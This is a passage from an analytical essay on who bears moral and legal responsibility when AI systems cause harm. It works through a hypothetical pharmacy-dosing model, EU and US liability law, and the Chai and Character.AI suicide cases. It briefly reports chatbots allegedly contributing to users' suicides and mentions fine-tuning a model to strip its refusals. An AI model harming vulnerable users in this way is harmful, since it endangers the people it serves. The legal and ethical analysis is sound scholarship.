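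This proves that results matter in their own right but not, as Gardner acknowledges, that failing is a breach of duty. He thinks the remaining step is short, but he leaves it to another paper to address Kant's argument that only a good will has unconditional moral value. Honoré's modest claim may not need that step. A person could owe an apology and some help because they had a reason not to cause the harm, even if they had no strict duty not to.

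Boonzaier (2020), in *Duties in Tort Law and its Theory*, shows how a reason of this sort could lead to repair. If you accidentally hit a cricket ball through a neighbour's window, you should have it mended, even if paying won't make anyone more careful in future. According to what legal philosophers call the *continuity thesis*, your reason not to break the window still applies after you break it, whether or not you were careful, and is now a reason to have it mended.

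Fault may affect whether the reason to repair harm outweighs the reasons against doing so. Repairing something is usually more burdensome than not damaging it, so if the reason to avoid the damage was outweighed, the reason to repair it often will be too. Boonzaier uses this to explain why courts usually require fault even though the reason for repair arises without it. There are exceptions, such as a famous Minnesota case of 1910 in which a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. Saving the ship was the right decision, but the ship's owner had to pay because nothing outweighed the dock owner's claim once the storm had passed.

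### Whose harm is it?

Under Honoré's theory, a harm belongs to the person whose action produced it, but usually more than one person's action did. A car hits a pedestrian only because the motorist was driving and the pedestrian was crossing the road. The economist Ronald Coase made the same point in 1960 about cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land and damage crops, where the damage depends on the presence of both the cattle and the crops. If causing a harm is enough to make a person responsible for it, the injured person is often responsible too, and the theory gives no reason to shift the loss to anyone else.

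The legal philosopher Stephen Perry pressed this objection in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law* (1992). He examined the main arguments for a duty to repair harm, including the argument that people who act voluntarily should bear the losses they cause others. He found them all flawed or incomplete, and favoured a principle based on fault.

Honoré could reply, as he and Hart had argued, that a person's responsibility for consequences normally stops where someone else freely intervenes. If I sell you a car and you deliberately drive it at your enemy, you are responsible for the injury and I am not. This principle rules out many remote causes, but it gives us no way to choose between a motorist and a pedestrian who were both simply going about their business.

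Another possibility is to rely on how we ordinarily describe events. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1973 that sentences like "A hit B" already identify who did what to whom. We say the motorist hit the pedestrian, even though the collision required both of them to be there. That seems right for collisions, but it helps much less when the harm comes from bad advice or polluted air, because there is no blow to describe.

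The better reply is to accept that several people can be responsible for the same harm. Adams thinks people often share ownership of risks, and he counts himself among those responsible for the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which happened when he was a child helping in his family's victory garden. He does not blame himself for it, but as an American he owes a willingness to share the burdens of any national response, and some humility towards the victims. In Honoré's own example, a motorist is responsible for helping a pedestrian who was entirely to blame for the accident. Two people can both owe help or an apology, and neither necessarily owes less because the other owes something too.

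Compensation is different because a loss has a fixed size. If the hospital bill is $10,000, saying that the accident "belongs to" both parties doesn't settle how much each should pay. So Perry is right that causation alone can't determine who should compensate whom, but Honoré never claimed that it could.

### Foresight and a chance to avoid the harm

Perry doesn't reject outcome responsibility altogether. According to Ewing, he holds that people are responsible for a harmful outcome if they had the capacity and opportunity to foresee and avoid it. This condition is less demanding than fault. It can cover a motorist who did nothing wrong, because even a careful motorist knows that cars sometimes kill people and could have taken the train. It excludes the friend with the cotton wool, who could not have foreseen what would happen.

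The condition is attractive because someone who could have avoided a cost has less reason to complain about bearing it. It also fits the law better than a fault requirement would. In *Tort Law as a Comparative Institution*, Finkelstein replies to another of Perry's papers, in which he wanted to add fault to a theory by the philosopher Jules Coleman. She uses Coleman's example of two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal is about to fall into a coma and takes some of Carla's insulin while she is out. He is justified, but he still has to compensate her. Cases like this count strongly against making fault a condition of compensation. They don't count against requiring foresight, since Hal knew what he was taking, and he also benefited from it.

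Another weakness, according to Ewing, is that a chance to avoid the harm may explain why it is *permissible* to make an injurer pay, but not why he should pay this particular victim. Suppose that all careless people paid into a common fund in proportion to their carelessness, and that injured people drew on it. Payments into the fund would be easier to avoid than tort liability, because they would not depend on whether the carelessness happened to hurt anyone. If avoidability were all that mattered, the fund would be fairer. To explain why the injurer should pay the person he injured, we need the idea that the injury is in some way *his*, which Honoré's identity argument was meant to support.

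Honoré would probably add that Perry's condition excludes Oedipus, who had no way of knowing that the man he was killing was his father. It would still be strange to tell him that his father's death had nothing to do with him. Foresight therefore seems to matter much more for compensation than for regret or apology.

### A bet that nobody agreed to place

Honoré admits that people can't choose not to act in the way that gamblers can choose not to gamble, and he writes of people being forced to make what amount to bets. But he denies that responsibility requires consent. People have to meet the requirements of friendship and citizenship even though they don't choose them. Adams says the same of families, in which people acquire responsibilities before they can understand what a responsibility is.

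That is a fair answer when only an apology is at stake, but it is weaker when the losses are large. Adams objects that it can be unjust to force people to make large bets, even at fair odds. Someone who would come out ahead on average may still be ruined by the first loss and never collect the gains meant to make up for it. Insurance helps a lot because it replaces a small chance of ruin with a regular payment. Adams sees nothing wrong with motorists passing on their risks in this way.

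Gardner thinks that the betting argument works but is more elaborate than necessary. Strict liability in law usually applies to particular activities, such as blasting. It is enough to warn people beforehand that anyone who takes up blasting will have to pay for the damage, since those who dislike the terms can choose other work, such as hairdressing. This is a better defence of the law than Honoré's, although it covers only activities that people can reasonably give up.

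A harder problem is that some people lose more than they gain. In the example with the $10 gains and $500 losses, a person who fails three times in 100 is worse off under the system, perhaps through no fault of their own. Honoré replied that the system benefits everyone who has the minimum capacity for it. According to Ewing, Perry responded that this is either trivial or false. If "minimum capacity" means a failure rate below the break-even point, everyone who has it gains, but only because the definition excludes those who lose. If it means the ordinary ability to make decisions, plenty of people have it and still lose overall.

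Gardner answers that negligence law disadvantages people of limited ability just as much, such as the farmer with the haystack. The unfairness, if it is one, comes from ignoring differences in ability, and we could correct it without ignoring outcomes. That is true, but it doesn't support Honoré's claim that the system was good for everyone.

Honoré offered another defence in the 1998 lecture. He argued that even people who earn more discredit than credit are safer because others have to answer for harming them, and that they too want others to see them as shaping their own lives. The protection is real, but a public insurance scheme could also look after them when they were hurt, without making them pay for the accidents they cause. The second argument is better because it gives even an unlucky person a reason to say "I did that". But it doesn't give them a reason to pay $500 each time,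 so Perry has the stronger argument about payment.

The gains and losses may also go to different people. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, considers past greenhouse gas emissions, where people blamelessly caused a problem for others who were not involved. The usual defence of no-fault liability appeals to social practices that are supposed to be beneficial, and it is hard to see what practice a Victorian mill owner shared with a farmer whose land will flood in 2080. Honoré's condition that the system be reciprocal plainly fails here. The principle of taking the rough with the smooth still holds, and is if anything more persuasive, because the farmer had no part in the gains and has even less reason to bear the loss. But since the mill owner is dead, anyone who pays now will be paying for a risk that someone else took, and it would take a further argument to show that they inherited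 the gains.

### Companies as bettors

Honoré held that businesses can be responsible as well as individuals, and Ewing defends this for corporations using Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency. The argument from identity is weaker here, since a company doesn't need self-respect as Havel did. But the betting argument fits a company that sells an AI model better than it fits most people. The company chose to enter the market, keeps the revenue when the model answers well, can estimate how often it will answer badly, and can try to insure against the damage. If paying for the harm would make the company lose money, it can withdraw the product, whereas a clumsy person can't stop acting. The condition of reciprocity fits less well, because customers rarely expose the company to dangers like those it creates for them. The case for holding the company responsible therefore has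 to rest mainly on its taking the losses along with the gains. Bankruptcy can prevent this: if a small fine-tuner has already paid out its profits to its shareholders when a customer's $1,000,000 claim arrives, she is left with the loss from a risk she didn't choose to take.

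## Which faultless party the outcome belongs to

The argument that a company should take the losses along with the gains applies to the developer, the fine-tuner and the pharmacy chain, so it does not settle whose loss this is. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several answers, which are easiest to compare in a case where nobody was careless.

Suppose the thoroughly tested model that gets one dose in 10,000 wrong is again used in a service that answers 1,000 questions about doses a day. This time, the developer and the fine-tuner told the chain about the remaining risk, and no pharmacist checks the answers. At $20 per wrong dose, the expected loss is $2 a day, while pharmacists would cost $2,000 a day, so by Hand's formula the chain may do without them. The customer then receives one of the wrong answers and loses $1,000,000.

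### Everyone who contributed

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a party must answer for a harm if it helped to cause the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, because every driver has a duty to prevent accidents. If the child's parents ask, he must tell them what happened and what care he took, even if they already know he wasn't at fault. Shrugging the death off as bad luck would be disrespectful and would harm them further. Kiener calls this *strict answerability*. It is strict because it doesn't require fault, but the driver owes an explanation, and sometimes an apology, rather than money.

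The chain and the fine-tuner clearly had an obligation to guard against wrong doses. The developer's obligation is less certain because it sold a general model. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system must guard against the risks normally associated with that activity. Since people ask chatbots about medicines, the developer is probably answerable too.

The obligation condition also helps with Perry's objection that too many people cause any given harm. The customer contributed to her injury by asking the question, and the company that rented out the computers contributed by running them. Neither had a duty to guard against wrong doses, so this argument gives no reason to call on them.

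Adding contributors also doesn't reduce each one's obligation to answer for the outcome. The customer can demand a full answer from each of the three companies. Kiener allows that a bigger contribution may strengthen this obligation, or make it sensible to approach that party first. But a party whose work had no effect on the outcome has no such obligation. When the customer read the misprint in the chain's table and never saw the model's equally wrong figure, the fine-tuner's examples did not contribute to the outcome.

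As Kiener admits, this view is hard to apply to AI systems because they have so many contributors that nobody can call all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. That is a real problem if the contributors are individual engineers, testers and designers, but a small one if they are three companies, since the customer can write to all three.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, reaches a similar result through the idea of delegation. The people using a machine delegate a task to it, and other people have already designed and approved it for that task. Porter attributes unforeseen harm to both groups, even though neither controlled the machine at the time. The chain belongs to the first group, and the fine-tuner belongs to the second because it trained the model for medical chat. The developer fits the second group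 less well because it did not design its model for this purpose.

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that blameless designers and deployers should apologise, explain what happened, make amends where they can and correct the system. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents apologise and help to clean up. Nobody thinks the parents poured the gravy, but it is hard to say where their influence on the child ends and the child's own agency begins. Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement* and says it also holds between developers and their systems, because developers choose the training data and decide when training has succeeded.

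The weak point is that Goetze measures the strength of these duties by how central the connection is to the party's identity. That makes sense for a parent, but a company can play down its duties by describing itself as a neutral supplier of technology. A better measure would be how much the company shaped the system's behaviour. Goetze is more useful on praise, saying that entangled parties may also take some credit for the good their systems do. A developer that advertises its model's scores on medical exams is claiming credit for the right answers, so it can hardly treat the wrong ones as someone else's concern.

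### The company the machine was working for

Lawyers call an employer's liability for wrongs that its employees commit at work *vicarious liability*. In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) proposes extending it to machines. The law would treat the machine as an agent that acts only for its deployer and has no rights or duties of its own.

The scope of this liability comes from a 1968 American case. A drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay, even though nobody could have predicted that particular act, because an organisation whose sailors cross a drydock after a night out runs a characteristic risk of damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, a wrong dose is a characteristic risk of a service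 that advises on medicines, but a ruinous share tip from the same service might not be.

For a faultless company to be liable, the model's conduct must also fall below what the law would expect of a reasonable person. If the customer's injury came from an interaction between two drugs that no reference book mentioned, a careful pharmacist would have given the same advice, and the chain would owe her nothing. If the model misstated a dose that any pharmacist could have looked up, the chain would be liable however thoroughly everyone had tested the model.

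Huberman leaves open whether "deployer" means the machine's user or its distributor. The machine pursues its user's goals, which supports reading it as the user. But the machine also behaves as its designers intended, and holding distributors liable would depart less from existing product law, which both support reading it as the distributor. For the pharmacy, the user reading is more convincing, because answering customers is the chain's work. Similarly, a hospital is liable for its nurse's mistakes even though a nursing school trained her. But if the customer had consulted a general chatbot directly, the "user" would have been the injured person herself. It seems better to define the deployer as the business that offers the service and decides how people encounter it.

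### The company that replaced a pharmacist

Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, would say that the chain did something wrong. On this theory, people owe one another human attention, which means noticing others, understanding their situation and adjusting in time to avoid hurting them. Someone who hands that work to a thing that can't do it wrongs the people affected, even if the thing is cheap and usually safe. Tilley uses this to explain strict liability for dynamite, which can't stop when a person walks into view. The same concern underlies the American rule against spring guns, since a person on the spot might realise that an intruder had come in by innocent mistake.

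The answer then depends on whether the machine replaces human care or assists it. In one of Tilley's examples, the Associated Press used software that mistook a split in Netflix's shares for a fall in their price and published the story without an editor seeing it. The software replaced human care, so strict liability should apply. If a reporter uses software to analyse court records and then writes the article herself, the software only assists her, so the ordinary law of negligence applies. Responsibility falls on the party whose labour the machine replaces. Here that is the chain, since the developer and the fine-tuner had no pharmacist's work for the machine to replace.

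The distinction would be easy to exploit. Tilley says Uber would have faced only a negligence standard for the Arizona crash because it had put a human in the car. The chain could likewise escape strict liability by appointing one pharmacist to approve 4,000 answers a day. Tilley could reasonably reply that such a pharmacist has no real opportunity to give care, but courts would then have to look at workloads as well as job titles.

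The factual premise is also out of date. Tilley was writing about systems that could not put what they detected into context, whereas a current language model can prompt the user for a child's weight or detect that a question sounds desperate. The claim that customers are owed *human* care in particular remains, but the theory itself limits it, because using a technology is no longer a wrong once a community comes to accept it as commonplace. Tilley warns against inferring acceptance from use when people cannot avoid the technology. The pharmacy's customer could have avoided it by going to the counter, provided the counter was still staffed.

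### The enterprise that profits

Keating (2025) argues in *Reasonableness and Risk* that those who run an activity for their own advantage should bear the cost of its characteristic risks, because it is unfair to leave the whole cost with whoever happens to get hurt. The customer gained something from the service, but nothing in proportion to $1,000,000. Spread over 1,000 dose questions a day, the expected loss is a fifth of a cent per question.

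Keating denies that this lets companies buy permission to injure people, citing a 1970 New York case about a cement plant that covered its neighbours' land in dust despite taking every available precaution. The court let the plant continue but made it pay for the damage. The payment was compensation rather than a fee, because the plant had harmed its neighbours, and keeping the gains while they bore the losses would have sacrificed their interests to its own.

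In an AI supply chain, the enterprise spans several companies. Suppose a conversation earns 50 cents, of which the deployer keeps 45, the fine-tuner 4 and the developer 1. If burdens should match benefits, the deployer should bear most of the loss, even if tests show that the developer's layer contributed most to the error.

Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, finds several gaps in the fairness principle. If it requires an actual benefit, a company whose service loses money would owe nothing, which can't be right. If an expected benefit is enough, paying may leave the company worse off than if it had never acted, so the duty to pay can't be explained as handing back a gain. Steel suggests asking whose interests justified the action. That test would cover a loss-making chain that launched the service to cut its costs. A charity that offered the same advice free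 to people with no pharmacy nearby would have a reason to compensate the customer, but perhaps no duty to do so.

The principle could also apply too widely, since nearly everything people do for their own ends puts others at some risk. Steel considers exempting the ordinary risks that come with doing anything at all. A friend who misremembers a dose has probably taken only an ordinary risk, but a company that answers 1,000 questions about doses a day knows statistically that some answers will be wrong.

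Finally, benefiting from a harm does not by itself make someone responsible for it. A rival pharmacy may gain customers after the accident and owe the injured woman nothing. Steel thinks that innocently causing a harm is one reason to compensate and that profiting from it may be another, and both reasons apply to the chain.

| View | Developer | Fine-tuner | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiener | Explanation, if guarding against wrong doses was part of its duty | Explanation, perhaps an apology | Explanation, perhaps an apology |
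| Goetze | Explanation, apology, correction, amends where possible | The same | The same |
| Huberman | Repair only if "deployer" means distributor | Repair only if "deployer" means distributor | Repair, if a careful pharmacist would not have made the mistake |
| Tilley | Nothing | Nothing | Repair, for replacing its pharmacists |
| Keating | Repair, in proportion to its benefit | Repair, in proportion to its benefit | Repair, probably the largest part |

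These demands are mostly compatible. All three companies can explain what they did, and each can correct its own layer. Three independent arguments support making the chain responsible for repair, namely that the service did the chain's work, replaced its staff and earned it the most money. The case for making a faultless developer or fine-tuner pay rests mainly on Keating's argument, and is weaker if they earned little from the service.

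### Acts that break the chain

Developers' standard reply is that somebody else's decision came between their work and the injury. This reply relies on the principle of free intervention in Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). In their example, A drops a lit cigarette and some bracken catches fire. If a breeze spreads the flames and the forest burns down, A caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and B deliberately pours petrol on them, B caused it. A later act breaks the causal chain only if it is free, deliberate and informed, and is done to exploit the situation.

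A later act does not by itself shift responsibility for an outcome away from the person who acted first. Imagine that B tried to put out A's fire with a can marked "water" that someone had filled with petrol. B acted freely and deliberately but did not know the can held petrol, and few people would say that responsibility for the fire had passed from A to B.

Fine-tuning in the test case is like pouring from the mislabelled can. The fine-tuner chose its examples freely, but it could not know which doses the adapted model would get wrong, and it did not want any to be wrong. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that fine-tuning can produce results far from what the examples seem to teach. The fine-tuner's act therefore does not break the connection between the developer and the injury.

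By contrast, someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals so that it will help them poison a relative knows what the training will do and intends to exploit it, so they are responsible for the poisoning. Even then, the developer may still be responsible too if preventing such acts was its job. In a 1948 English case, a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked, and a thief walked in. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator was still liable because the point of locking a door is to keep thieves out.

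The chain's launch is harder to classify because its suppliers had told it about the one-in-10,000 risk, though it didn't know about the particular error. But it was using the model for the purpose for which the fine-tuner had sold it, not exploiting a danger its suppliers had left in place, and a supplier can't reasonably treat the use it was paid for as an interruption. Disclosure does strengthen a supplier's claim that its customer knowingly took on part of the risk, since a supplier that kept quiet can't say its customer's choice was informed.

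### Open release and continuing access

This reply is stronger for a developer that publishes its weights than for one that keeps the model on its own servers, because strangers may change the published model many times for purposes the developer never heard of. Some of those changes will be deliberate misuse.

But the developer chose to give up control of the model. On Honoré's account, it made its bet by releasing the weights, and that bet covered whatever strangers would innocently do with them. The outcome still belongs to the developer even though it can no longer control the model, just as a driver is still responsible for a car that can no longer be stopped.

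Release makes more difference to what people can ask of the developer afterwards. They can still ask for an explanation and a warning, but only a developer that hosts the model can correct the copy that injured the customer. That developer can keep changing the model while the deployer uses it, and it chooses each day to keep the model running, so leaving a known error uncorrected may become a fault.

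Whether the developer profits also matters. A research group that gives its model away may earn nothing from the services others build on it, in which case Keating's argument hardly applies. The argument applies more strongly to a company that releases weights to win customers for its other products.

### The Chai case

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had taken his own life after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow said that he had become very anxious about climate change, and that he would still be alive without those conversations. The chatbot's contribution to his death is an allegation, because suicide rarely has a single cause and press reports cannot establish how much the conversations mattered.

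Chai Research both ran the app and fine-tuned the model behind it. Its founders told the news site Vice that they had started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that the research collective EleutherAI had released for anyone to download in 2021. One founder, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had worked to make the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. The other, William Beauchamp, said that after hearing of the death, the company had hurried to add a notice offering help when users raised dangerous subjects. Vice's reporters tried the app and still obtained harmful material about suicide. EleutherAI had already warned, in the notes it published with GPT-J, that the model was not a product in itself, might produce harmful text, and was not meant to be deployed without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation.

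Fine-tuners rarely clear the developer in public. Rianlan's statement comes close to what Kiener calls taking responsibility, in which a party comes forward so others can hold it answerable without singling it out arbitrarily. The statement does not prove that GPT-J contributed nothing, which would require a test with a different base model.

The intervening-act principle helps EleutherAI more than it helps the developer in the pharmacy case. Chai intended to make the chatbot more emotional, and the published notes included a warning about harmful text, so Chai was better informed than the pharmacy fine-tuner. But Chai did not aim to cause anyone's death, so its act does not completely break the chain of responsibility leading back to EleutherAI. EleutherAI charged nothing for the model and could not alter Chai's copy. If it took due care, the most anyone could ask of it is probably to explain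 what it knew and clearly warn other users of GPT-J.

Either organisation could point out that the last act was the man's own. But the principle requires that act to be free, and severe distress can make a person less than free. In 2008 the House of Lords held a British employer liable for the suicide of a worker after an accident at its factory caused him to become severely depressed. The Belgian man, by contrast, was reportedly anxious before he turned to the chatbot. Chai may also have been at fault, depending on what it knew about vulnerable users and which safeguards it could have added before March 2023.

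## Liability: who pays and in what shares

The pharmacy's customer will recover her $1,000,000 only if a legal rule makes somebody pay it, because moral arguments about whose harm it is don't bind a court. Different rules are based on different senses of responsibility.

### The sense of responsibility behind each rule

| Legal rule | What someone normally has to prove | Senses of responsibility it follows |
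|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The company broke a promise it had made to the claimant | Role |
| Negligence | The company owed her care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | Role, causal, fault |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Causal, outcome |
| Vicarious liability | Someone working for the company wronged her in the course of the job | Outcome, through the company's relationship with the wrongdoer |
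| Criminal liability | The company broke the law, usually with intent, knowledge or recklessness | Capacity, fault |
| Compensation fund | She has an injury of the kind the fund covers | None |

A pharmacy chain that took every care would defeat a negligence claim but might still lose a product liability claim. The customer may have no contract claim if the advice was free.

A company can't escape any of these rules by blaming the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

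### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). They apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, while a directive of 1985 still governs older products. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither law. Lawmakers corrected it in May 2026.)

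The directive counts software as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compensation covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, and the financial losses that result. The customer can therefore claim her medical bills and lost earnings. She could not claim for money lost on a bad share tip from the service, because the directive does not cover financial loss without one of these kinds of damage. It protects only human beings, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI.

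The chain might object that the wrong dose was only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on an aching joint for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice. The recitals (explanatory notes) to the European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) likewise state that information is not a product. But they also list AI systems as software and say that a manufacturer is liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. I think the customer has the better argument, because the chain gave her a program meant to work out an answer to her question, and the program failed to do so. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

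All three companies could be liable:

| Company | Why it could be liable | A defence specific to its position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It made a defective component, the base model | The defect came from the design of the finished service, or from the instructions of the company that built it |
| Fine-tuner | It made a defective component, or substantially modified someone else's product | As a component maker, the same as the developer's; as a modifier, that the defect was in a part it did not affect |
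| Pharmacy chain | It had the service designed, or sells it under its own name, which makes it the manufacturer | None: it answers for defective components that it built in |

If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim against whoever imported the model. She can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies. Someone else's contribution to the accident does not reduce what that company owes her, but her own carelessness can.

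Where product safety law has no test of its own, a fine-tuner substantially modifies a model if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. The amount of compute used does not matter, so training on 10,000 medical conversations could be enough. But if the developer had foreseen medical fine-tuning, as it probably should have, the change would not be substantial under this test, and the fine-tuner would be liable only for what it made itself.

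A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes authorising someone else's modification and being able to supply updates. A developer that hosts fine-tuning on its own servers will therefore find it hard to use this defence by pointing to the fine-tuner's later work. A developer that publishes its weights has a better chance of using it, though a licence that expressly permits fine-tuning might count as authorisation.

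### Proof, defences and open-source models

The customer has a good chance of proving her case even though the companies hold most of the evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose the evidence it holds. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A dose ten times too high could count as such a malfunction.

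If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, she does not have to explain how the AI system works. A defendant can rebut all these presumptions, and the swap tests described earlier would be a good way to do so.

A company can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company knew. The model that gave one wrong dose in 10,000 passed 3,000 test questions, but a test of 50,000 would have had a more than 99 percent chance of exposing an error. This defence should therefore fail, even if the smaller test was reasonable. The chain's best argument would be that a service this accurate, perhaps more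 accurate than a human pharmacist, was not defective. The directive removes the need to prove fault but does not make companies pay for every injury.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The exemption doesn't cover a company that supplies open software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A release like EleutherAI's GPT-J would probably qualify for the exemption, which would leave a company in Chai's position liable for the whole product.

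### National adoption

Each EU country must pass its own law to implement the Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that no government bill had reached Austria's parliament by 4 December.

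A directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until a country has put it into national law. If a country is late in doing so, a customer there would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The customer might also be able to sue the state for the delay.

Even countries that meet the deadline will have different rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose to require less proof from claimants who have trouble proving their case. The directive does not expressly permit that variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

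The EU has no equivalent law for claims based on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act does little for an injured customer, because its fines go to public authorities. In an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that European businesses are not fully protected either when large AI companies' experiments harm them.

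### Proposals in the US Congress

The most detailed American proposal, the AI LEAD Act, concentrates liability on the developer. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and Hawley argued that parents who can sue the maker of a defective toy car should be able to sue the maker of a defective AI product. Developers would face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Liability for unreasonably dangerous products would be strict, which Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains would make a developer liable even if it had used "all possible care".

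A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters, for example, the product's purpose or design.

According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, other deployers can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. They can ask the court to dismiss the claims against them if the developer is before the court and can pay.

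The pharmacy chain used a medical model to give medical advice, as its suppliers intended. Under the US bill it could probably leave the case, but under the EU directive it is the most obvious defendant. The EU result seems fairer, because the chain chose to replace its pharmacists and earned most of the money. The US bill does at least give the chain a reason to prefer a supplier that can pay damages. Neither of the bill's categories fits the fine-tuner well. If the fine-tuner counts as a deployer, it escapes liability whenever the developer had authorised the fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuner's own examples caused the error.

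The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the injuries happened earlier, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* listed it as still in committee in June 2026.

Hawley has also proposed a narrower bill about hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced it as the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October.

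*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The developer's test is labelled "reckless design" but is closer to ordinary negligence, so it is easier to meet than the operator's. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability. The bill would not help the pharmacy's customer, because no hacking was involved.

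Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a third proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties are people with no contract with the developer, such as the owner of a computer that an agent damages. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Until Congress acts, most American claims will depend on state law.

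### Separate and joint liability

Suppose a court holds all three companies liable and assigns 40 percent of the damages to the developer, 35 percent to the fine-tuner and 25 percent to the chain. The fine-tuner is insolvent and uninsured. Under *separate liability*, also called several liability, each company owes the customer only its own share. Under *joint liability* (lawyers say "joint and several"), she can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

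| Rule | Developer | Fine-tuner | Chain | Loss left with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | $400,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Joint liability, with the missing share divided | $615,385 | $0 | $384,615 | $0 |
| Joint liability, with the missing share left on the chain | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the two solvent companies divide the $1,000,000 loss in proportion to their shares, so the developer pays 40/65 and the chain pays 25/65. In the third row, the customer collects everything from the chain, and local law lets the chain recover only the developer's original 40 percent, so the chain bears more than twice its own share.

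One of the companies should bear the missing $350,000 rather than the customer, though the chain may complain that it is paying for somebody else's wrong. Although the chain's share is 25 percent, on the earlier error rates its layer was more likely than not a but-for cause of the whole injury. The chain also chose the fine-tuner and could have checked whether it was insured, while the customer had probably never heard of it.

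This argument is weaker against a developer that published its weights and never chose the fine-tuner. In that case, it may be fairest for the chain to bear more of the missing share, as in the third row.

The EU directive requires joint liability to the injured person but leaves recovery between companies largely to national law. Some American states apply joint liability only to defendants above a certain share, often 50 percent. Under that rule, the customer would lose $350,000 because no company's share was that high.

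### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February, and she alleged that the chatbots had contributed to his death. She also sued the company's founders and Google, their former employer, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired them in August 2024.

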